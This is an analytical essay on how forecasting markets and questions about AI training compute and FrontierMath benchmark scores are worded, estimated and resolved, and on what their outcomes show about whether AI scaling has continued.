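Questions about cost are also ambiguous because the cost of a training run can be calculated in several ways. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* opened in June 2023 and takes answers in millions of dollars. If a company trains for three months on a $10 billion cluster that it expects to last four years, it uses up roughly $600 million of the hardware. Renting the same chips might have cost a different amount, and a journalist might report the full $10 billion. The cost field in Epoch AI's database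 counts the used-up share of the hardware plus energy, and is filled in for only 6% of models. The first part of the Metaculus question resolved at $178 million. Its range stopped at $1 billion, which would be a tight limit for later years.

Relying on a government finding also failed. In February 2024 Metaculus opened *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which asked whether the government would find that a model had reached 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Forecasters put the probability at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP that same day. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which was well over the threshold by outside estimates.

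Manifold has a set of markets on training runs in China, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and several deadlines. To resolve YES, a market needs a credible public report, before the deadline, that places the run in China and includes a valid calculation of its FLOP. Without such a report it resolves NO, even if the run took place. In Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China*, with a deadline at the start of 2025, a trader asked Matthew Barnett whether GLM-4, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, counted. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In May 2025 the comment had no reply and the market was still unresolved at 77%. A Manifold market with the same criteria and a 2027 deadline stood at 82% in April 2025. In both cases the run had probably happened, but it was uncertain whether anyone had published a report that met the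 criteria.

Where a run takes place matters more at the higher threshold. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* stood at 73% in May 2026, with a 2027 deadline. One trader bought NO at 86%, arguing that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek increasingly train in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run would not count. The market could therefore resolve NO even if a Chinese company trains a model well above the threshold.

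Noa Nabeshima's Manifold market, *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*, covers the best model with freely available weights on 1 July 2025. Traders choose among ranges of compute, but the list skips from "3 × 10^25 to 10^26" to "3 × 10^26 to 10^27", leaving out 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The prices shown in December 2024 add up to about 100%, so the page was not hiding an option. The gap matters because traders put 38% on the range just below it and 30% on the range just above. Some of that 68% presumably belonged in the missing range, but there is no way to tell how much. The best open model may also use less compute than a weaker one, so a low answer could mean that developers had found more efficient methods, without showing whether large runs still produce better models.

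The most careful criteria come from a platform run by the research organisation RAND. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025 and asks about 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. It has separate answers for American and other developers, and both can resolve YES. The rules are as follows:

- A developer's own statement about training compute takes precedence over an outside estimate.
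- If the developer publishes nothing, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate and ignore the confidence rating attached to it.
- If Epoch AI no longer publishes estimates, the administrators consult experts or other research organisations.
- The model's publication date must fall before the deadline. A YES takes effect from that date, and later forecasts earn no score.
- If it emerges that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27, the question is void.

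These rules remove most of the ambiguities in the other questions. A run in Malaysia by a Chinese company counts, because the database sorts models by the developer's country. A model that a company trains but keeps private does not count, because it has no publication date. The rules set no limit on how long the administrators wait for Epoch AI, and they leave the hardest part, determining the training compute, to Epoch AI's methods.

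### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff estimate a model's training compute when the developer has not stated it. They prefer to count operations. Running a token through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. If the model passes over its data more than once, each pass counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

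The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and a utilisation rate, which is typically 30–50% for large runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an early image model, took about 2,500 chip-days. The chips had a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

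Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, to estimate its training compute both ways. Epoch AI's notes give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP based on 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP based on about 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The results differ by 9%, so when a developer discloses all the inputs, the methods are accurate enough for almost any threshold question.

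Developers of the largest models seldom disclose enough to calculate training compute. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. Only one, Inflection-2, has a total reported directly by its developer, and eight have no figure.

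### Imputed compute

When there is too little information for either calculation, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate compute from a model's score. For example, if models trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP typically score 80%, a model of unknown compute that scores 80% gets an estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI repeats this for many benchmarks and takes the median of the estimates.

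Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of models where it was known and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model over the 10^25 threshold. An automated trader on Manifold's China market cited 1.5 × 10^25 as that model's compute, so such errors can affect market prices.

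Imputing compute from benchmark scores also becomes less accurate near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens. On a logistic curve, a one-point change in score at 95% shifts the logarithm of the compute estimate about five times as much as the same change at 50%. If one point corresponds to 10% more compute at 50%, it corresponds to about 65% more at 95%.

The larger problem for a test of scaling is that imputed compute partly measures performance. If a laboratory trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and got a disappointing result, as would happen if scaling had hit a wall, imputation would assign the model a lower figure, and a question about 10^27 FLOP could resolve NO even though the run had taken place. If another laboratory reached a high score with a small run and a better method, imputation would credit it with a large run. In both cases the record would hide the mismatch between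 compute and capability, which is the evidence a sceptic about scaling needs.

Epoch AI advises against using imputed compute figures to analyze how benchmark scores depend on compute, and it labels them so that users can filter them out. It did not impute compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how long they compute while answering. Nor did it do so for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because methods had improved since the reference models came out and the estimate would have been too high. These decisions are sound, but they leave the newest models without a figure.

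A threshold question resolved using imputed compute is more like a benchmark question than its title suggests. A YES can still be informative, since it requires a capable model, but counting it alongside a YES on a benchmark question counts much of the same evidence twice.

### The first models above 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision. The identity of the next model is less certain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) reported that estimates put two public models over the threshold. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the only other model with a figure above 10^26 is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. Its figure is 1.5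 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok-3, has an imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25. If that is too low by the method's average error, the true figure is about 1.4 × 10^26. In its note on Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model in compute, although the list puts Grok-3 about seven times higher. A question on how many models had passed 10^26 by mid-2025 could reasonably have resolved as one, two or three.

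### An estimate near the threshold

Epoch AI's confidence ratings correspond to 90% ranges. "Confident" means the true figure is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31.

The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it deserves the "Confident" range, the 90% range extends a factor of 3 each way, or 0.477 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a normal distribution on that scale, this distance is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.29. The threshold of 10^27 is twice the estimate, which puts it 0.301, or 1.04 standard deviations, above the estimate. The chance that the true figure is at least 10^27 is then about 15%.

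| Rating | 90% range, either way | Chance that a run estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP passed 10^27 | Estimate needed to be 95% sure of passing 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 15% | 3 × 10^27 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 31% | 10^28 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 37% | 3.1 × 10^28 |

These percentages are based only on the estimate and its range. Someone who knew that the company lacked the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP would give lower percentages.

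Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, an estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 produces a YES, while an estimate of 5 × 10^26 does not. Even if the higher estimate were rated "Confident", there would be a 44% chance that the run had fallen short of the threshold. Ignoring the ratings is still defensible, because requiring 95% certainty would in effect raise the threshold to about 3 × 10^27. But if the ratings are ignored, a YES based on an estimate just above the threshold should change people's beliefs very little.

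The highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, so a question about the "highest estimated computation" tends to overstate the compute of the model that holds the record. But a threshold question depends on whether any run has passed the threshold, which can be likely even when every individual estimate is below it. If five runs each had an independent 15% chance of having passed 10^27 FLOP, the chance that at least one had done so would be 56%.

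### Missing figures

In an August 2026 audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether 62 models had a figure for training compute. The models were chosen for their importance and for what had been published about them. All 35 open-weight models had a figure, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026.

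The sample does not cover every model, so the exact proportion means little. The more important pattern is that open-weight models are well documented but seldom the largest, while the candidates for the largest training run are mostly closed. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random, since disclosure depends on the developer, the period and whether the weights are public. The gaps also make it hard to test the return on compute directly, because only seven models in the sample had both a compute figure and a METR time horizon.

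This makes the recent record hard to interpret. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was already the largest when RAND's question opened a year earlier. Fivefold growth over that year would have raised the record to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either the largest runs have stopped growing at the old pace, or they have kept growing and nobody outside the companies can measure them. The flat record is therefore poor evidence that the scaling of training runs stalled in 2025.

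### Reinforcement learning and the "training run"

Traders in Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *End of pre-training era for language models*, bet on whether a leading language model would use more FLOP in fine-tuning than in pre-training before 2026. Pfau defined fine-tuning broadly, to include all reinforcement learning and any training on synthetic data. One trader objected that this made little sense, because pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning needs very little data. After a new version of Grok came out, another trader congratulated Pfau and admitted being wrong, because reinforcement learning had grown much faster than expected.

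Pfau was less sure. The deadline passed without any figures to settle the question, and on 9 January 2026 Pfau reopened the market until the end of the year, as the criteria allowed. Pfau offered to resolve it sooner if someone produced the FLOP numbers for a 2025 run. A commenter proposed Grok 4, for which a published figure suggested more compute after pre-training than during it, but called this "pretty weak evidence". The market stood at 37% in March 2026. If the answer is still unclear at the end of December, the market will resolve N/A.

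With that rule, the price reflects the chance that the event happened given that someone publishes usable numbers, because traders get their mana back after an N/A. A company might be more willing to publish them if it was proud of how much reinforcement learning it had done, and in that case the price should be higher than the overall probability that the event happened.

Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what counts as a "training run". In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters using every token the model reads. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six.

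Suppose a laboratory generates a trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and trains on a quarter of them. Generation takes 2 trillion operations per parameter and training takes 1.5 trillion. An estimate based only on parameter updates will include 43% of the total, while one based on chip-hours will include all of it. Epoch AI's guide allows either method. The choice hardly matters for older models, as the Llama 2 calculation shows, but for a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning it could decide whether the estimate exceeds a question's threshold.

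It is also unclear where a run begins and ends. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3, and Epoch AI treats the two as one when counting models above a compute threshold. The compute field in Epoch AI's database adds the later training to the original, so a company that kept training the same model for two years could pass 10^27 FLOP without ever doing an unusually large run. The database has a separate field for fine-tuning compute, but Epoch AI had filled it in for only 7% of models by November 2026, so users can rarely separate the stages.

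The total also leaves out the computation that companies use for trial experiments, for generating synthetic data and for models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A company that moves compute from the final run into synthetic data may put more into improving its models without its largest run growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy investment in experiments. It adds that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other model at the time but was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people suspect xAI lacked the other laboratories' improved methods. If they are right, a company with weaker methods can hold the record for training compute, and the size of its run is a poor guide to how much other companies gain from compute.

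### Remedies

Naming an estimator in the question prevents most disputes. One of the answers in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* is that "Epoch AI will estimate" a training run of more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anyone can check whether Epoch AI has published such an estimate. But the forecast then depends on Epoch AI's access to information as well as the size of the run. This makes a "no" weaker evidence about training compute than a "yes", because a run that large could take place without Epoch AI having enough information to estimate it.

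The easy threshold in the previous section had a 90% chance of YES if scaling had continued and 60% if it had stalled. Suppose Epoch AI estimates only 40% of the runs that qualify. The chances of a YES fall to 36% and 24%. Their ratio is still 1.5, so a YES is as informative as before. But a NO would lower a 50% probability that scaling had continued only to 46%, instead of to 20%.

A precedence rule like RAND's settles conflicts between a developer and an outside estimator in the developer's favor. This makes sense because only the developer knows the true figure. But the developer also chooses what to include, and has reasons to exaggerate to investors or to stay under a regulatory threshold. Many statements are also too vague for the rule to apply. Inflection announced that its model Inflection-2.5 had used "40% of the compute of GPT-4", which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's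 estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, assuming that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The first figure is below the 10^25 threshold and the second is exactly on it, and it isn't obvious whether a rule that prefers developers' statements would apply to a percentage of another developer's undisclosed total. The rule would work better if it applied only when a developer stated a total in FLOP and made clear which stages of training it included. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* at least separates reported figures from estimates, so readers can see which kind they are using.

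A late settlement date leaves time for new evidence, which sometimes appears. Denain and Wu, for example, used evidence that emerged after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. But until a question settles, forecasters can't learn how accurate they were, and on a market their money stays tied up. Pfau's extra year had not led to an answer by March. A fixed wait of about a year after the deadline seems reasonable, provided the estimate still covers only models published before the deadline.

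Annulling a question prevents a guess from being recorded as a fact. But frequent annulment biases the set of resolved questions toward companies that publish their figures. RAND's rule of annulling questions whose threshold a model had already passed is a good use of annulment, because the premise of such a question is false. Annulling every question for which a closed developer had published nothing would remove most questions about recent leading models, according to Costa's figures.

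Question writers should probably name an estimator, define which stages of training count, wait a year before resolving, and annul only if the estimator has stopped work. These steps don't help when there is no information to estimate from. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* accepts a calculation by Epoch AI only if it is based on a disclosed FLOP count, and companies have stopped disclosing those. The 55% it showed in May 2026 was only a starting price, because no one had traded on it.

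Data centres are harder to keep secret than training runs. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits. In September 2026 the largest it knew of, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a single run used the whole site at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^27 FLOP in about 41 days. A platform could resolve a question about the largest site's capacity without the developer's help. The answer would show how large a run a company could do, but the company may still use most of that capacity to serve customers.

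## Questions about reaching a benchmark score by a date

Outsiders can often measure a model's benchmark score but can seldom measure its training compute. Once a company sells access to a model, anyone who has the problems can run the test. All three platforms have asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, which also works on training compute.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 98%

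Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models already scored above 90% on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, each with an answer a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI tested six leading models at the launch, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

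Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 25.2%. At the end of January 2025 it reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller model that could run Python code during the test. Epoch AI's own tests took longer to show scores that high. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. By May 2026 the top score was about 52%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 then reached 87%. By then Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems.

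These scores are for the main set of about 300 problems, called Tiers 1–3, or for an early version of it. In July 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that top models now score too high for it to separate them.

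### The questions side by side

The Manifold user sponge set a low and a high threshold in *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* and *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. Metaculus used 85% in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* Polymarket used 90% in two markets. The first ran to the end of 2025, and the tracking site Accrue reproduces its rules in *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* The second is *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025). Polymarket also asked whether Gemini 3 would reach each of four FrontierMath scores by 31 January 2026. Another tracker, Struct, shows the lowest of these in *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

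| Question | Dated forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: over 30% in 2025 | 99% bid once the result was out, early 2025 | YES, 20 February 2025 |
| Manifold: over 80% in 2025 | Orders at 35–40%, early 2025 | NO, 1 January 2026 |
| Metaculus: over 85% before 2026 | 14%, 1 November 2025 | NO |
| Polymarket, on Accrue: 90% in 2025 | – | NO, as no model came close |
| Polymarket: 90% before 2027 | 17%, 25 April 2026; 23%, 13 May; 83%, 15 June | Open until 31 December 2026 |
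| Polymarket, on Struct: Gemini 3 at 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% by 31 January 2026 | 0.1% for the 40% threshold in the last trades | NO on all four |

Polymarket's second 90% market rose by 60 points in about a month, on less than $20,000 of new trading. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Epoch AI had published its corrected problems on 12 June. Traders may have been reacting to the better model, the corrected problems or both. A small trade could also have moved the price, because Orrery's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* showed only $6,600 of open orders on 25 April.

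Manifold's traders had not expected the rise either. The user Bayesian's market, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, stood at 40% on 15 November 2024, at 29% a month later, just before the o3 announcement, and at 35% on 19 April 2026. On 9 May, another Manifold market, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, had 17% on 2026. It had only 11 traders, and they had left 4% on 2025, although that year was already over.

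### What the rules have to fix

Sponge's 30% market resolved YES based on a test that OpenAI ran itself. The market's description quotes Epoch AI's launch announcement and has no rule about whose results count. A trader asked sponge under the 80% market whether outside claims would count, but nobody answered. On a related market, a trader pointed out that OpenAI's 32% was more than double Epoch AI's figure for the same model. If only Epoch AI's results had counted, the 30% market would have stayed open in February. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% would still have resolved it YES by the end of the year, but a question with a July deadline would probably have resolved NO.

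Two traders disagreed about reported scores under Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The trader bens thought that developers have strong incentives to inflate their scores, and that a score means nothing unless every model takes the test under the same conditions. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% score was genuine, and thought it fair for a system to make many attempts and compare them without seeing the answer key, since people will use such systems in practice. Bayesian has the better case if the question is what AI can do. But a test of scaling compares one model with the next, so there bens is right to want fixed conditions.

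The selection of problems can also decide how a question resolves. OpenAI's early tests used a version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI later tested models on 290. The mix of difficulty also changed. According to Epoch AI, Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the earlier version and 20%, 40% and 40% of the later one. A model that solved 55% of Tier 1, 30% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 31% on the earlier version and 27% on the later one, so a question about reaching 30% would resolve differently depending on the version used.

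Polymarket's 90% rule refers to "the FrontierMath Exam" without naming the tiers. A trader could now propose YES by citing GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives as 98%. Another could dispute it by citing Claude Fable 5's 87% on Tiers 1–3. The Gemini 3 rule avoids this by specifying Tiers 1–3 and Epoch AI's leaderboard, but some uncertainty remains because "a consensus of credible reporting may also be used". In February 2026, the creator of a Manifold market about reaching 80% before 2027 clarified which tiers count, and Manifold summarises the clarification as Tiers 1–3 only.

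Repeated attempts also raise scores. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, so its combined score was 17%. Pooling answers raises human scores too. At Epoch AI's 2025 competition, eight teams of mathematicians and strong students solved 19% of the problems on average and 35% between them.

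By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once across all of Epoch AI's runs, according to a trader on Manifold. A question about reaching 50% could therefore have resolved YES if it allowed pooled attempts, though no single run had come close. Retrying has limits, however. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher chose ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them.

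A question should also specify which tools a model may use and how many tokens. Epoch AI lets models run Python and use up to a million tokens per problem, counting both input and output. It raised the limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models kept running out, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. Forecasters on Metaculus listed a ban on tools as a reason to expect NO on the 85% question. If they read the rule correctly, a score of 90% on Epoch AI's standard test might not have counted.

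The differences can be much larger than a few points. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games, depending on the software that connected it to the test. If a question's threshold fell between those scores, the choice of software would determine whether the model reached it.

The most ambitious budget rule comes from AI Digest, which ran a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. It excludes any run whose computing cost more than a person's wages for equally good work. AI Digest's rules, which Manifold copied for a market on the year's best FrontierMath score, also exclude pass@k, because mathematicians normally get to submit one answer.

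In the comments on the first version, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a trader asked how o3's 25% would count under the wage rule. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the run had cost, so Eli Lifland, answering for the survey, made an estimate:

- OpenAI had shown a score of 8% as well as the 25%. Lifland guessed that o3 had cost $20 per problem for the lower score and $10,000 for the higher one.
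- People might need about $200 per problem to reach 8% and $1,000 to reach 25%.
- With costs on a logarithmic scale, the line for o3 crosses the line for people at about 16%. Above that score, o3 cost more than people would have.

Lifland then decided that an ambiguous tweet by an Epoch AI employee had probably been about total costs rather than costs per problem. The estimates for o3 fell to $7 and $1,200, and the lines crossed at 24%, which moved o3's counted score from the "10–20%" answer to the "20–30%" answer. The wage rule is sensible because it excludes results that nobody could afford to use, but it can't be applied reliably while companies keep their costs secret.

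A technical fault can come close to deciding a question. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on 290 problems, ten kept failing because of errors in the connection to Google's servers, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. Gemini scored 38%, or about 110 right answers. Polymarket's lowest threshold was 40%, which required 116, so Gemini would have had to solve about six of the ten lost problems to reach it. At its usual rate it would have solved about four, which means NO was still the likelier result. According to Struct, 1,778 people had traded $613,000 on that threshold.

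### Where to put the threshold

After o3's result, a 30% threshold was too close to test much about scaling. A year was a long time to gain the remaining five points, and companies could gain them without a larger training run. OpenAI gained them in six weeks with a smaller model.

The thresholds from 80% to 90% had the opposite problem in 2025. Suppose someone agreed with the 14% that Metaculus showed on 1 November and thought continued scaling and a wall equally likely. On the assumption most favourable to the test, that a wall would have made YES impossible, the chance of YES under continued scaling would have been 28%. The NO would then lower this person's belief in continued scaling from 50% to 42%. The drop would be smaller if YES was also possible with a wall.

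Errors in the benchmark also limited how high a model could score. In early 2025 Bayesian estimated that about 10% of the problems had a faulty question or answer, so 90% looked much harder to reach than 80%. A model that solved every sound problem might have stopped just short of Polymarket's threshold. The low odds of reaching 90% therefore partly reflected doubts about the test rather than about AI. The estimate was too low, since Epoch AI's correction in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

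A threshold in the middle can still waste information if the result falls close to it, as Gemini 3's did. A numeric question avoids this. On 22 February 2025, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% was far below that range but far above the 2% of a year earlier. Progress was fast, though slower than these forecasters expected. The 85% question would also have resolved NO if the best model had scored 5%, so its result doesn't show how fast progress was.

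Several thresholds on one page recover some of this detail, but only if the forecasts for them can differ. On 15 May 2026, Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) gave Gemini an 86% chance of reaching 40%, 63% for 45%, 62% for 50% and 54% for 60%. At these prices, a Gemini model that reached 45% had an 86% chance (54/63) of reaching 60% as well. Traders seem to have expected one new model to pass all three upper thresholds if Google released it and Epoch AI tested it in time. If so, the prices for those thresholds were mostly forecasts of when the model would be released and tested.

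### How Manifold rebuilt its answer buckets

The first version of the market that used AI Digest's rules offered five score ranges as answers: 2–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–100%. These were reasonable when the best score was under 2%. After o3, the top range became the strong favourite, with a probability of 89% on 18 January 2025. That range was so wide that the market didn't show whether traders expected a year-end score of 31% or 95%.

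After a trader suggested new buckets, Manifold opened a replacement market and promised to do the same for any other market in the series where AI exceeded expectations. It had not started with 20 narrow buckets because it thought they would spread the available mana too thinly, leaving each price easy to move. This is a real constraint on a play-money site, but replacing the buckets midway also has drawbacks. The two sets of prices don't form one series, and the people who chose the new limits already knew about the surprise that made them necessary.

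The rebuilt market had these prices on 29 October 2025:

| Best score in 2025 | Price |
|---|---|
| 0–35% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 5% |

The bottom bucket was now the wide one, but its width did little harm here. If OpenAI's 32% from January counted, a result in that bucket would mean the record had risen by less than three points since then, which is closer to a test for a stall than anything in the first version. If AI Digest rejected the 32%, the same bucket could cover a large rise from a much lower starting point. Traders were still arguing in the autumn about whether the 32% counted.

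The user SG chose even wider buckets for Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* On 12 July 2025, traders put a 56% probability on the bucket from 40% to 74%. The rules required "a rough consensus of AI experts" that the score was valid but didn't specify how to establish one. The description also wrongly attributed the benchmark's problems to competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

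### Other ways to raise a score

Reasoning for longer at run time can raise a score without further training. In an October comparison from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The training compute was identical, so the two extra problems came from the software and about 50 times as much spending. According to Polymarket's page on the Gemini scores, Google's multi-agent system similarly raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Tier 4 from 19% to 48% in May 2026.

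The effect of better training data is harder to separate out. A laboratory can collect more mathematics, or use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and FrontierMath consists entirely of such problems. The model may then improve much more at mathematics than at other work. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra has the highest mathematics score, 170. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A record FrontierMath score therefore does not reliably indicate general progress.

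Companies could also tune a model to the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. The samples are too small for the difference to mean much, but the results show no sign of leaked answers. This comparison could not detect training on similar problems, because that would raise both scores.

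A model can also reach a right answer by a shortcut, which raises the score as much as a full solution would. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

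If a benchmark has a fixed budget, a company cannot reach a question's threshold just by spending more at run time. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AIs the same 68 unsolved problems and $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none, so scores have plenty of room to rise. A later model could still score higher because of better data, though, and $300 will buy more computing as prices fall.

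### Contests for first place

Some of the busiest AI markets are on which company will lead a ranking. Polymarket has a monthly market on which company has the best AI model, based on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, has a similar market on the coding average at LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. The Kalshi market resolves to the company with the top score at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026.

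A question about which company will lead a benchmark on a given date has a winner even if all progress stops. A complete halt would make the current leader almost certain to win, so a high market price for the leader is compatible with a scaling wall. On 27 August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Kalshi's traders were paying nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median probability of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. The traders and experts disagreed about which companies would release new models before the deadline. The size of the improvement in those models hardly mattered, because a gain of just over two points would be enough for OpenAI to overtake.

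A company can win without doing a large training run itself. The fifth-place model came from Abacus.AI, which made it by fine-tuning Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI, and all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. The panel put the chance of that at 9.5%, so the prices of the listed companies' contracts should add up to less than a dollar.

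Polymarket once combined a leaderboard question with score thresholds in a single market. Struct's *Google Gemini Parlay* required Google to lead Chatbot Arena on 31 January 2026 and Gemini 3 to score at least 40% on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Gemini 3 missed the FrontierMath threshold, which was enough to resolve the market NO. Nobody could infer from that result whether Google led Chatbot Arena or how well Gemini 3 did on Humanity's Last Exam.

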